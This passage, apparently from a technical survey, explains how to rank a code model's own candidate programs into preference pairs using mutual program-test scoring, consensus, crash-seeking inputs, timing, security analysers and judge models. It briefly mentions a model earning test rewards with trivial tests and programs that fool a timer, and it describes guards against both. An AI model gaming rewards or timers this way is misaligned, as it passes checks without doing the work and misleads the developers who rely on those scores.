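| Test t1 (A and B pass) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Test t2 (A passes) | 1 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Test t3 (C passes) | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In round 2, for example, B gets half of its old score (0.5) plus half of t1's score of 1.5 (0.75), which makes 1.25. B and C each passed one test, but B scores higher because another program also passed B's test, and the gap grows every round. With the settings that Zhang and colleagues used, a damping factor of 0.85 and ten rounds, C would stay at 1.0 while the scores of A and B would grow by roughly half every round.

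A test that every program passes, such as one that asserts that true is true, adds the same amount to every program's score, so it doesn't change their ranking. The researchers also discard pairs whose scores are equal or nearly equal.

They checked the ranking on HumanEval, where the true tests are known, by sampling 15 programs for each task, along with tests, from the same model. The mutual scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the programs' actual correctness, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones. Counting the tests each program passed gave 0.77, and separating programs that passed every test from the rest gave 0.61. With five samples, the mutual scores' correlation fell to 0.74, while 50 samples barely improved on 15.

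The order of the pairs also mattered a lot in training. The table shows HumanEval pass rates for three models trained on pairs that the researchers built in different ways from the same kind of data.

| How the pairs were chosen | DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | Phi-2 (2.7B) | MagiCoder-S-DS-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on pairs | 31.5 | 48.8 | 73.2 |
| At random | 21.3 | 22.6 | – |
| Passes all tests, over fails any | 34.8 | 49.4 | 76.2 |
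| Most tests passed, over fewest | 37.2 | 50.6 | 78.7 |
| Mutual scores | 42.1 | 57.3 | 83.5 |

Random pairs cost the smallest model ten points and Phi-2 more than 26. This matters because a stronger model wrote all the programs. If the trained models had gained merely from seeing a better model's code, random pairs should have helped them too. (The damage is still surprisingly large. The researchers sampled with a lot of randomness, so many of the programs were presumably poor, and random pairing would have chosen the poor ones half the time.)

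Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with CodeT, an earlier method that scores a program by multiplying the number of tests it passes by the number of programs that pass the same tests. CodeT brought MagiCoder to 76.2 on HumanEval, less than counting passed tests alone did. But CodeT normally relies on about 100 samples, and here it had 15.

Mutual scoring is a sophisticated kind of majority vote, so it fails when many candidates share a bug. Suppose one program for the duplicate exercise sorts the list and three don't. The model wrote three tests. The first expects True for 1, 1, 2, and all four programs pass it. The second correctly expects True for 1, 2, 1, and only the program that sorts passes it. The third wrongly expects False for the same list, and the three broken programs pass it.

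Every program passes two of the three tests, so counting passes gives a tie and no pair. Under the update rule with d = 0.5, the wrong test scores 2.0 after one round, because three programs pass it, and the right test scores 1.0. After two rounds, each broken program scores 3.0 and the correct one scores 2.5, so the method ranks the broken programs above the correct one. The high correlation on HumanEval is probably due in part to the tasks, which are short exercises that a strong model usually gets right, so the majority can be trusted. On tasks where most candidates are wrong, the same procedure could easily do worse than the simpler ones.

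#### Joining each program to a test

In *DSTC*, Liu and colleagues select both programs and tests from the grid. They choose the program that passes the most tests and combine it with the hardest test it passes, meaning the one that the fewest candidates pass. To find the rejected program, they take the easiest test that at least one candidate fails. Among the programs that fail it, they pick the one that passes the fewest tests. In the grid above with programs A, B and C, the chosen combination is A with t2 and the rejected one is C with t1.

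In the second, more unusual step, Liu and colleagues paste the test below the program, with a line in between stating that the code should satisfy the following assertions, and train on the combined text. The label is then right in one sense even if the test is wrong, because the chosen program passes the test below it and the rejected one fails. However, the model partly learns to write programs and tests that match, which is not quite the same as writing correct programs.

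The selection did improve the pairs. According to tests by DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the chosen program was right and the rejected one wrong in 36.9% of the pairs, up from 26.2% in the baseline data. These figures and the published accuracy of the chosen and rejected programs also determine the shares of the other kinds of pair.

| | Rightly ordered | Reversed | Both correct | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
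| The worked example above | 66% | 3% | 9% | 22% |
| *DSTC* baseline data | 26% | 4% | 19% | 51% |
| *DSTC* after selection | 37% | 2% | 15% | 46% |

The selection raised the ratio of correctly ordered pairs to reversed pairs from about 6 to about 22, which is as good as in the worked example. However, nearly half of the pairs still contain two incorrect programs, which dilutes the set.

The effect on StarCoder2-15B was small but mostly positive. The HumanEval+ score rose from 62.2 to 66.5, while DPO on the baseline pairs left it at 62.2. KTO was more sensitive to bad labels. Training with it on the baseline data lowered the HumanEval score from 72.0 to 62.8, while training on the selected data raised it to 73.8. Liu and colleagues conclude that both steps are necessary. Their results support this on HumanEval but not on MBPP, where the model scored slightly higher without the pasted tests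 (76.7 against 76.4), a difference of one or two tasks.

#### Training the test writer too

A fixed set of tests becomes less informative as the model improves, because more programs pass. In *ZeroCoder*, Fan and colleagues therefore train a single model to write both programs and tests. They use online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps producing new candidates and learns from them as soon as they are scored, so there are no ranked pairs, but their scoring method would also work for pairs.

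At each step the model writes eight programs and eight tests per task. A rule called a selector uses the grid to pick the programs that seem most likely to be correct. These earn a reward of 1 and the others 0. A test earns a reward if a program from the selected group passes it, plus a bonus for the share of planted faults it catches in that program. The bonus keeps the model from collecting rewards with trivial tests. Its weight rises during training, so the model first learns to write valid tests and later learns to write tests that catch more faults.

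Before training, Fan and colleagues also dropped tasks whose grids had too little variety, which they measured by rank. A grid's rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. It is 0 if every program fails every test and 1 if every program passes every test. They kept tasks with a rank of at least 2, which left each model with between 990 and 1,396 of the 5,000 problems in APPS, a collection of coding exercises and contest problems.

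| Training of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Average coding score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7 |
| Fixed tests by the untrained model | 31.1 |
| *ZeroCoder*, selecting programs by number of tests passed | 35.1 |
| *ZeroCoder*, best selector without known answers | 39.8 |
| *ZeroCoder*, selector adjusted on ten tasks with known answers | 42.2 |
| The same without the bonus for catching planted faults | 35.3 |
| Known solutions and tests for every task | 43.2 |

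The best selector without known answers relies on assumptions about how often wrong programs pass wrong tests. Changing one assumption slightly lowered the score from 39.8 to 36.3, and a developer without known answers couldn't have told which setting to use. The right setting also changes during training, as the model gets better at writing programs and tests. Fan and colleagues found that the share of selected programs that were wrong fluctuated and sometimes rose, a problem they call selector drift.

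They keep ten tasks with an expert solution and trusted tests. Before every step, they try 80 settings of the selector on these tasks and use the one that picks correct programs most often. Trying the settings takes 2% of the computing time, compared with 83% for running the programs and the planted faults.

Ten labelled tasks were enough to come within a point of full supervision. The result held for the other two models, which scored 21.1 against 21.6 and 35.8 against 35.4. Still, single runs of this kind seem to vary by a few points. When the researchers gave the best fixed selector the same ten tasks as extra training data, its score fell from 39.8 to 37.1, though there is no obvious reason why ten correct labels would do any harm.

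### Agreement among candidates

If a developer has inputs but no expected outputs, the only evidence of correctness is the candidate programs themselves. *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (Zhang, Cheng and Hu, 2026) introduces ConSelf, a method that uses this evidence to pick both the tasks and the pairs.

The model first writes three short observations about a task, such as a likely pitfall or a possible strategy, and then five programs based on each. All 15 programs run on the same inputs. Programs with identical outputs on every input form a group, and the spread over the groups gives the task's semantic entropy:

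H = −Σ p log p,

where p is each group's share of the programs. Programs that crash on every input don't count. If all 15 programs behave alike, the entropy is zero. If all 15 behave differently, it reaches its maximum of 2.71 (with natural logarithms). ConSelf drops tasks with zero entropy, which offer nothing to compare, and tasks with high entropy, on which the model seems to be guessing.

For the remaining tasks, each program gets a consensus score, which is the share of candidates that gave the same output, averaged over all inputs. The program with the highest score becomes the chosen one in up to three pairs. During training, each pair's weight is the chosen program's score, so the model learns less from a pair when fewer candidates agreed with the chosen program.

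Suppose 15 programs for the duplicate exercise run on the lists [1, 1, 2], [1, 2, 3] and [1, 2, 1]. Ten sort the list, four don't, and one always returns True. The entropy is 0.80. The programs that sort the list are correct and have the highest consensus score, 0.89, compared with 0.73 for the four that don't sort and 0.60 for the one that always returns True.

If the numbers are reversed, so that ten programs omit the sort and four include it, the entropy is still 0.80 because the groups have the same sizes. The broken programs now score highest, at 0.87, and the pairs get almost the same weight as before. The filter and the weighting therefore treat this case like the previous one. Zhang, Cheng and Hu acknowledge that a model can fail consistently, but their filter removes such a task only when all the programs fail in the same way.

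How often the majority is right depends on the model. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the correlation between a task's entropy and its true pass rate was about −0.7, so agreement was a good sign of success. For the weaker CodeLlama-7B, the correlation was only −0.33, about the same as the correlation between the share of programs that crashed and the true pass rate.

The experiment used the descriptions and inputs, but not the expected outputs, of 19,764 tasks from TACO, a collection that includes many contest problems. Scores are averages over several benchmarks and three runs.

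| | CodeLlama-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.5 | 61.6 | 71.6 |
| Imitating the consensus programs, all tasks | 32.2 | 57.9 | 70.0 |
| DPO on consensus pairs, all tasks | 33.7 | 60.1 | 71.8 |
| ConSelf | 35.7 | 63.3 | 74.4 |

All three models improved by a modest 2.7% to 4.0% of their original scores. Without the filter, training on consensus pairs made two of them worse. Filtering also mattered more than weighting. DeepSeek-Coder's final score was 2.2 points lower without the filter and 1.0 point lower without the weights.

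When the researchers checked DeepSeek-Coder's pairs against the withheld answers, only about 15% had a correct program chosen over a wrong one with nearly all tasks included. That share rose to more than 60% as they tightened the limit on entropy. The best results came from a middle setting, because the strictest one left too few tasks.

They chose that limit for each model on a separate set of TACO problems, presumably using known answers. Like *ZeroCoder*, then, the method needs no answers in the training data, but a few help in choosing its settings. A developer with even a few dozen trusted tests can use them to choose settings or, before building thousands of pairs with a scorer, to estimate how many correct and wrong programs it accepts.

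### Inputs that make programs crash

A program that crashes or never stops on a valid input is wrong, whatever the expected output is. Software testers have long used this fact to find bugs by feeding programs unusual inputs, a practice known as fuzzing. *ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) builds fuzzing into training.

For each of about 4,500 CodeContests problems, a single model writes 16 programs and then 16 inputs meant to break them. Huang and colleagues label an input desirable if it crashes some programs but not others, because it tells them apart, and undesirable if it crashes none. They discard any input that crashes all 16, since it is probably invalid. They then use KTO to train the model to write more of the desirable inputs, with a penalty on long ones. For the programs, they train the model to imitate its own best candidates rather than using a ranking loss. They repeat the procedure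 for five rounds.

*ACE* describes its method accurately as needing no "ground-truth code", but the method still relies on the dataset's own tests. The score that selects programs combines the share of crash-seeking inputs that a program survives with the share of the dataset's tests that it passes, and a program must reach a minimum on both.

Running without crashing is weak evidence that a program is correct. The incorrect duplicate program, which omits the sort, never crashes on a list of whole numbers. On a list that mixes numbers and words, it still runs, while the correct program crashes, because Python can test a number and a word for equality but can't sort them. Huang and colleagues discard inputs that violate a task's specification, so the ranking of these two programs would depend on whether that check rejects the mixed list.

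| First-attempt pass rate | MBPP | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 25.6 | 41.7 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-4B after *ACE* | 35.8 | 46.7 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 24.1 | 23.2 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after *ACE* | 28.8 | 29.3 | 38.9 |

These gains of 5 to 10 points are larger than ConSelf's, as expected for a method that uses the true tests. They reflect both the crash-seeking inputs and the imitation of programs that pass the supplied tests, and the imitation alone might have produced much of the improvement. The results were mostly better than those of ReasonFlux-Coder, a rival model trained with tests that have expected outputs, but its 7-billion-parameter version scored slightly higher on MBPP, at 29.5. Crashes are most useful as a supplement when the supplied tests cover few cases, since they can expose a program that handles every ordinary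 input but fails on an empty list.

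## Scoring speed, security and readability

When several candidate programs for a task pass every test, the tests can't rank them. The programs may still differ in speed, security and readability. Timers, security scanners and judge models can rank them on these qualities, but some of these scorers are far more reliable than others.

### Timing programs

The same program rarely takes exactly the same time twice, because other programs on the computer also use the processor. Suppose program A takes 100 microseconds on average and program B takes 110, with a standard deviation of 10% for single runs. A developer who times each program once will find B faster about one time in four. If the developer instead compares averages of 50 runs each, the chance of this mistake falls to about one in a million.

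The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, which is 0.1, or 10%, in this example. Averaging n independent runs divides the uncertainty by √n, so 50 runs reduce it from 10% to about 1.4%. That is precise enough to compare A and B, but not two programs that differ by 1%. In practice, the runs aren't fully independent. A background job can slow all 50 runs of one program and none of the other's, so it helps to repeat the whole measurement in separate processes.

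The choice of inputs matters at least as much. A slow but correct program for the duplicate exercise compares every number with every other number. On three distinct numbers, it makes three comparisons, while the program that sorts first makes two after sorting. On 10,000 distinct numbers, the slow program makes about 50 million comparisons, while the other makes 9,999 after sorting. But if the long list begins with 1, 1, the slow program stops after one comparison and finishes first. Good timing inputs are therefore large and don't let a poor program finish early.

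Counting the processor instructions that a program executes avoids most of the noise in timing it, but ignores time spent waiting for memory. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) ranked 352 pairs of programs by instruction count, using inputs chosen to expose slow code. Neither method catches a program that fools the timer.

### Fast and slow pairs in *Code-Optimise*

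In 2024, Gee and colleagues sampled 100 programs per task at a temperature of 0.6. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and this moderate setting gave programs that were often correct but still varied in speed.

Each program was run 50 times, and the timing was accepted if the coefficient of variation was at most 0.1. Otherwise the 50 runs were repeated, up to 1,000 times, and a program that never met the threshold counted as failed. The whole procedure was carried out in five separate processes, and the results, which typically varied by about 1%, were averaged.

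The researchers then used DPO with three sets of pairs: passing programs over failing ones, fast passing programs over slow passing ones, and the two sets combined. They trained for 30 epochs, or passes through the training tasks, and drew a fresh pair for every task at the start of each epoch. For StarCoder-1B, drawing fresh pairs worked better than keeping the same pair throughout. For comparison, they trained models to imitate either all of their own passing programs or only the fastest quarter of them.

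Training on the best pairs reduced the median runtime, averaged over four models, by up to 6% on MBPP, the source of the training tasks, and by up to 3% on HumanEval, whose tasks the method had not used. The results for individual models are much less consistent. The table shows the change in runtime compared with the untrained model, so negative numbers mean faster programs.

| Model | MBPP, fast-over-slow pairs | MBPP, imitating the fastest quarter | HumanEval, fast-over-slow pairs | HumanEval, imitating the fastest quarter |
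|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | −5% | −8% | −5% | +5% |
| StarCoder-3B | −1% | +2% | +5% | +4% |
| CodeLlama-7B | +3% | +18% | −13% | −21% |
| CodeLlama-13B | −7% | −5% | +3% | +13% |

Training on pairs that ranked faster programs above slower ones made two of the four models' programs slower on HumanEval, and the largest gain in the table came from imitation. The combined pairs increased the runtime of StarCoder-1B's programs on HumanEval by 54%. Repeated timings agreed to within a few percent, so timing noise can't explain differences this large. With results this uneven, an average gain of 3% on new tasks is weak evidence that the models learned to write faster code in general.

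The effect on length was clearer. After training on pairs that ranked a faster program above a slower one, CodeLlama-13B's median MBPP solution shrank from 223 characters to 116. Training the model to imitate its fastest programs instead raised the median to 348 characters, and training it to imitate all of its passing programs raised it to 523. Training on pairs shortened code by up to 48% on MBPP and 23% on HumanEval, while imitation made it longer for every model.

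Gee and colleagues read dozens of solutions to find out why. The imitating models often added example calls, print statements or the start of another exercise after the answer, which takes time to write and sometimes to run. Models trained on pairs left most of this out and sometimes also chose a better algorithm. For the duplicate exercise, the untrained model compared every number with every other. After training on fast-over-slow pairs, it compared the length of the list with the number of distinct values.

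Training on fast-over-slow pairs also improved correctness, even though both programs in each pair were correct. It raised CodeLlama-13B's first-attempt pass rate on HumanEval from 27.8% to 32.6%, nearly as much as training on passing-over-failing pairs, which raised it to 33.2%. Perhaps shorter answers give the model fewer chances to make mistakes.

While developing *CodeDPO*, Zhang and colleagues repeated *Code-Optimise* on eight other models for comparison. The pass rate on MBPP rose for seven of them, but the pass rate on HumanEval rose for only two and fell by more than two points for four. Training on a few hundred MBPP exercises seems to improve a model mostly on MBPP problems.

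### Larger speed gains

*CodeDPO* ranks programs by speed after scoring programs and tests against each other. Zhang and colleagues assume that any test the highest-scoring program passes is sound. They time every candidate on those tests, with a heavy time penalty for failing one, and pair the fastest candidate with the slowest. This produced 21,000 speed pairs, which they mixed with 93,000 correctness pairs.

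After training, the models' programs ran 1.25 to 1.45 times as fast, and between 20% and 45% of the solutions became at least 10% faster. For Phi-2, the average time on HumanEval+ fell from 0.250 to 0.172 seconds. The researchers counted only tasks that a model solved both before and after training, so the gain doesn't come from solving easier tasks.

These gains are several times those of *Code-Optimise*, but the comparison isn't fair. A stronger model wrote the programs in the *CodeDPO* pairs, and the tests in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are more demanding. The models also learned from both kinds of pairs at once, so the speed-up can't be credited to the speed pairs alone.

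A pair of whole programs doesn't show which part makes one faster. In *SkelDPO*, Yu and Lyu (2026) try to isolate that part. For each task in APPS, they time the correct solutions as Gee and colleagues did, but with a limit of 0.01 on the coefficient of variation, and take the five fastest and the five slowest. They build a "skeleton" of the fast solution by leaving in place any token that appears in all five fast programs and replacing every other token with a placeholder. They build a slow skeleton from the five slow programs in the same way. For the duplicate exercise, the fast skeleton might keep "len" and "set" while the slow one keeps "for" and "range".

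Training combines a DPO loss on whole programs, weighted 0.8, with one on skeletons, weighted 0.2. The training set has 2,880 pairs of each kind. *SkelDPO* takes its solutions from the dataset, not from the model, but the same steps would work on a model's own candidates if at least ten of them passed.

Yu and Lyu tested five models on Mercury, a set of 256 LeetCode tasks. Its speed score gives a correct program credit for the share of known solutions it beats and gives a failed program none. Dividing this score by the pass rate therefore shows how fast the correct programs are on average.

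| Training of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Pass rate | Speed score | Speed score divided by pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 24.2 | 0.85 |
| Imitating fast programs | 57.0 | 42.5 | 0.75 |
| DPO on whole programs | 59.3 | 43.7 | 0.74 |
| *SkelDPO* | 63.3 | 45.0 | 0.71 |

The speed score nearly doubled because the model solved more than twice as many tasks. Its correct programs beat a smaller share of the known solutions than before, perhaps because they now included solutions to harder tasks. Compared with DPO on whole programs, skeletons raised the pass rate for all five models, but the last column rose for two models and fell for three. On this evidence, skeletons mainly help models write correct programs.

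Giving skeletons too much weight lowered the pass rate. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a pass rate of 38.3% without skeletons, 41.4% with a skeleton weight of 0.2, and 37.1% with a weight of 0.9. Yu and Lyu also describe a task on which the *SkelDPO* program was shorter and neater than the program it was compared with, but slightly slower.

### Ranking by security

A static analyser searches a program's text for risky patterns without running it. For example, Bandit, a free analyser for Python, flags calls to "eval" because "eval" runs whatever text it is given as code. Analysers are fast and need no tests, which makes them attractive for ranking thousands of candidate programs.

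Security scanners find few differences between programs written for ordinary tasks, however. On a collection of contest problems, *SecureCodeRL* (2026) reports that 96.3% of one model's programs triggered no alerts from the Bandit scanner, although only 14.3% passed the tests. A developer who wants pairs ranked by security needs tasks in which a carelessly written program would be dangerous, such as building a web page from a visitor's input.

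*ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) has another language model write such tasks from a public catalogue of software weaknesses, for about $5 per type of weakness. The model in training answers them, and an analyser flags the vulnerable answers. The model in training is then given each flagged program and its alert, and rewrites the program. If the analyser finds nothing wrong with the new version, that version becomes the chosen program and the original becomes the rejected one.

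Pairing a program with its repaired version is more complicated than pairing it with any answer that the analyser doesn't flag, but the two versions are more likely to differ in the flaw itself. An unflagged answer may avoid the dangerous operation altogether, perhaps by leaving out part of the task, and then the model can't learn from it how to perform the operation safely.

The share of vulnerable programs fell from 50.6% to 33.5% for Phi-3-mini and from 52.0% to 26.0% for CodeLlama-7B. Training on human repairs to public code lowered the shares only to 44.7% and 40.3%, respectively. The models' ordinary coding scores rose slightly.

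Those scores depended on a second set of pairs. A model that learns only from repairs may add security code even where it breaks the program. Xu and colleagues therefore added pairs for ordinary tasks in which the plain answer was chosen over the repaired program. When they kept 70% of these pairs, 25.6% of the programs were vulnerable and the coding score was 45.1. When they kept only 10%, the share of vulnerable programs fell to 5.9%, but the coding score fell to 15.3. Ranking the models by the analyser's results alone would have put the 10% model first despite its low coding score.

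#### How far to trust an analyser

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) compared alerts from Bandit and a similar tool, Semgrep, with independent checks: security tests on the SecEvalPlus benchmark, real attacks on running web applications on BaxBench, and a judge model on RiskyPy. The table covers only working programs, all written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. Its last column uses the formula from the section on correctness, with "no alert" in place of "passes the tests".

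| Benchmark | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged | Rightly ordered pairs per reversed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 4% | 2% | 1.9 |
| BaxBench | 32% | 36% | 0.9 |
| RiskyPy | 94% | 86% | 2.4 |

The unit tests in the earlier worked example gave 21 correctly ordered pairs for every reversed one. Here the ratio is about two to one at best, and on BaxBench the analyser would have reversed more pairs than it ordered correctly. The calculation pools programs from different tasks, so the analyser may do better at ordering two answers to the same task. The SecEvalPlus figure also rests on only 12 flagged programs. Even so, these results suggest that a lack of alerts is not enough reason to choose a program.

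Analysers miss some flaws partly because they look for dangerous code that is present. *SPLASH* (2026) points out that a missing check, such as a web page's check that the visitor has permission, often leaves no pattern to match. False alarms arise because the rules don't account for what the program is meant to do. On BaxBench, the most common alert was for a network setting that the task required.

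Lunghi and colleagues gave models the alerts while the models wrote code, without training them. On RiskyPy, the methods that used alerts increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but when the judge model assessed security, the gain was significant in only two. *ProSec* may have a similar problem, since static analysis both ranked its pairs and measured its results, though its repairs at least address a specific alert. A developer who has the resources to write security tests that attack each program would have a much better scorer.

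*ProSec* comes closest to training a model on pairs of its own programs ranked by a security scanner. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) instead takes its pairs from another model and uses a loss focused on the parts of the code that affect security. That loss could also suit pairs made up of a program and its repaired version, because the two usually share most of their lines.

### Ranking by readability

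No program can measure readability directly, so developers usually have a person or a judge model assess it. In the code preference study mentioned above, Liu and colleagues tested people and judge models on CodePrefBench, a set of 1,364 pairs of programs. Each human answer is the majority view of three software developers. The model scores date from 2024, and current judge models are probably better.

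| What the judge had to pick | Three developers | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| The correct program | 84.9% | 68.9% |
| The faster program | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| The more secure program, according to an analyser | 59.7% | 99.5% |
| The program that developers would rather use | – | 71.7% |

The models were poor judges of correctness, given that guessing would score 50%. Their near-perfect security score shows only that they agreed with an analyser on pairs in which GPT-4o had repaired a flaw the analyser found. The developers rated most of these pairs equally secure, and each such answer counted as half right.

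The last row comes closest to measuring readability. The researchers started with 309 pairs and kept 145, dropping those on which the developers disagreed or had no preference. If people agree on fewer than half of the pairs, a judge model's ranking of the rest is largely a matter of taste. Human comparisons are also slow and expensive, taking each developer nearly eight minutes per pair and costing about $6 per pair for all three developers.

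Comments can mislead a judge. Leaving them in the programs lowered the accuracy of two trained judges on correctness, from 63.0% to 59.1% and from 59.5% to 53.3%. Removing comments solves this problem but works poorly for scoring readability, since good comments make code easier to read. For readability, it is safer to leave them in and show the judge only programs that have already passed the tests.

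JetBrains, which makes programming tools, used a judge model to train a commercial 4-billion-parameter model that completes code while a programmer types, described in *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025). After imitation training, the model still wrote long-winded code and sometimes filled an empty function with a line that only reports that the function isn't finished. The researchers sampled several completions at different temperatures, had the judge label them good or bad, and trained the model on the resulting pairs with DPO.

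On JetBrains's own benchmark, the share of completions that exactly matched the original code rose from 30.4% to 42.7%. The completions also became shorter and closer in length to the original code. Scores fell on three public benchmarks, by 0.7, 2.2 and 4.1 points. Pavlichenko and colleagues argue that two of these benchmarks don't reflect how people use completion. They may be right, but none of the benchmarks measures readability, so the evidence that the code became easier to read is mostly indirect.

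### Combining several qualities

The safest way to combine qualities is to rank by correctness first and compare speed, security or readability only among programs that pass, so that a fast but broken program never ranks above a slow but correct one. However, this leaves fewer usable pairs, because a speed pair needs two passing programs with clearly different runtimes. In a trial by Yu and Lyu, a model wrote 300 correct programs for one task, and most were less than 1.5 times as fast as the slowest.

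Skipping the correctness step is especially risky when scoring security, because a program that doesn't run can appear secure simply because attacks on it fail. When Lunghi and colleagues passed alerts to DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on BaxBench, the share of applications that their attacks could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share of working applications also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and were secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

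A developer can also build a separate set of pairs for each quality and train on the mixture, as *Code-Optimise*, *CodeDPO* and *ProSec* do. Each pair then compares programs on a single quality, and failing programs remain useful. But the developer has to choose the proportions, and the collapse in *ProSec* shows how much they can matter. In *Code-Optimise*, the combined set improved both correctness and speed but was not the best choice for either. On HumanEval, it brought CodeLlama-13B to a pass rate of 31.9%, slightly below the rate with either set alone.

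A weighted score combines all the qualities into one number, a common approach in online reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for every program. *SecureCodeRL* subtracts a penalty for Bandit alerts from the reward for passing tests, and *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses a composite reward that includes a trained model's estimate of vulnerability. The same kind of score can rank candidate programs to form pairs, and it can reflect small differences in several qualities at once.

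A weighted score can rank a broken program above a working one. Suppose tests count for 70% of the score and a clean security scan for 30%. A program that passes all ten tests but triggers one alert scores 0.70. A program that passes only six tests but triggers no alerts scores 0.42 + 0.30 = 0.72, so it becomes the chosen program in the pair. If the alert is false, as often happens, the chosen program is less correct and no more secure.

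Developers can avoid trading one quality for another by accepting a pair only if the chosen program is better in one respect and no worse in any other. This rule doesn't require weighting the qualities against each other, but it discards every pair in which the faster program is harder to read or the safer one is slower. Enough pairs may remain with 100 candidates per task, but often won't with eight.

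## Choosing which programs to pair

After the scorer has scored the candidate programs for a task, the developer chooses which ones to pair. A ranking loss responds to every difference between the two programs in a pair, including differences unrelated to quality, so a model can learn quite different things from the same eight candidates, depending on how they are paired.

Suppose a model writes eight programs for the duplicate exercise, and a developer tests each on ten lists, five of which contain a duplicate. The figures below are invented, and the runtimes are for a list of 10,000 different numbers.

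| | What the program does | Tests passed | Runtime | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Compares the length of the list with the number of distinct values | 10 | 0.2 ms | 25 tokens |
| B | Sorts the list, then compares neighbours | 10 | 0.9 ms | 55 tokens |
| C | Compares every number with every other, with comments | 10 | 2,500 ms | 80 tokens |
| D | Sorts the list, but crashes if it is empty | 9 | 0.9 ms | 60 tokens |
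| E | Same as B, but the loop stops one step early | 8 | 0.9 ms | 55 tokens |
| F | Same as B, but without the sort | 6 | 0.8 ms | 48 tokens |
| G | Always returns False | 5 | 0 ms | 15 tokens |
| H | Same as B, but with a missing colon, so it doesn't run | 0 | – | 54 tokens |

### What different rules would teach

A simple rule is to pair the best candidate with the worst. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using this rule to train chat models. A judge model scored four answers to each prompt, and when several tied for last place, the developers used up to two of them.

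In the example, A, B and C tie for first place. If the developer breaks the tie by runtime, the pair has A as the preferred program and H as the rejected one. But H needs only a colon to be correct, and training on this pair makes its whole approach less probable, including the sort. In *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) object to ranking by pass rate because a program that fails most tests may need only a small repair, and one that passes most of them may still contain a serious bug.

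Pairing every passing program with every failing one gives 3 × 5 = 15 pairs. These cover all five faults, but C, which is very slow, is the preferred program in as many pairs as A. If speed matters, the developer can add a pair that ranks A above C.

Close pairs are more specific. B and E differ only in the number that sets where the loop ends, so ranking B over E identifies the bug. However, that ranking depends on only two tests, and the ranking of B over D depends on only one, the test with the empty list. If that test is wrong, B and D are ranked in the wrong order.

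Requiring a minimum gap in score protects against such errors. One wrong test can change the difference between two programs' scores by at most two, by failing the program that should pass and passing the one that should fail. If the measured gap is at least three, the higher-scoring program is therefore still the better one even if any single test is wrong. If the chosen program must also pass every test, this rule leaves nine pairs, all with F, G or H as the rejected program. The model then learns to sort the list and to attempt the task, but learns nothing about the subtler bugs in D and E.

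If the chosen program doesn't have to pass every test, the number of pairs rises to 16. One of the additional pairs is D over F, which favours sorting but also promotes a program that crashes on an empty list. When enough candidates pass every test, there is little reason to include pairs like this.

### Whose mistakes to use

Zhang and colleagues (*PLUM*, 2024) tested whether it matters which model writes the candidate programs. They trained four models of about 7 billion parameters with KTO, first on each model's own programs and then on programs from four other models. In every run, the passing and failing programs came from the same model, so that model's style couldn't reveal whether a program passed. The scores are averages over HumanEval, MBPP and their more thorough versions.

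| Source of the candidates | CodeQwen1.5-Chat | DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct | MagiCoder-DS | MagiCoder-S-DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.8 | 71.8 | 66.1 | 71.9 |
| The model itself | 79.3 | 76.2 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 78.4 | 76.0 | 68.4 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 78.1 | 75.2 | 68.6 | 75.3 |
| Codestral-22B | 77.3 | 74.6 | 68.3 | 74.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 79.0 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 73.8 |
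| The model itself, but with mutated failures | 73.9 | 69.4 | 61.2 | 71.6 |

Each model did best when trained on its own candidates, but for three of the four, the lead over the next best source was only 0.2 or 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. More surprisingly, for three of the four models, programs from the 22B and 33B models helped less than those from the 1.3B and 1.5B models, so the strength of the source model clearly wasn't what mattered. Training on candidates from any of the four outside models was still better than no training.

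Nechnech and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026. When they trained a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on candidates from a Qwen model, the DeepSeek model's score with KTO fell from 12.7% to 11.2% on LiveCodeBench but rose from 79.3% to 80.5% on HumanEval.

The last row of the table shows a much larger effect. For this row, Zhang and colleagues made the failing programs by mutating programs that had passed. They swapped arguments, changed operators, negated conditions, shifted loop limits or altered return values. All four models did worse than before training. DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct scored 69.4 with mutated failures and 76.2 with its own failures. Part of the drop may come from wrong labels, because the published procedure checks only that a mutated program is still valid Python. For example, if a mutation swaps the two arguments of a function that returns the larger of two numbers,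 the program is still correct but is labeled a failure.

Programs that don't run also made poor rejected examples. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same chosen programs but used only programs that don't run as the rejected ones, most results were worse than with programs that ran but failed a test, and some were worse than with no training. They therefore removed programs like H before pairing.

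#### Why a model's own mistakes help more

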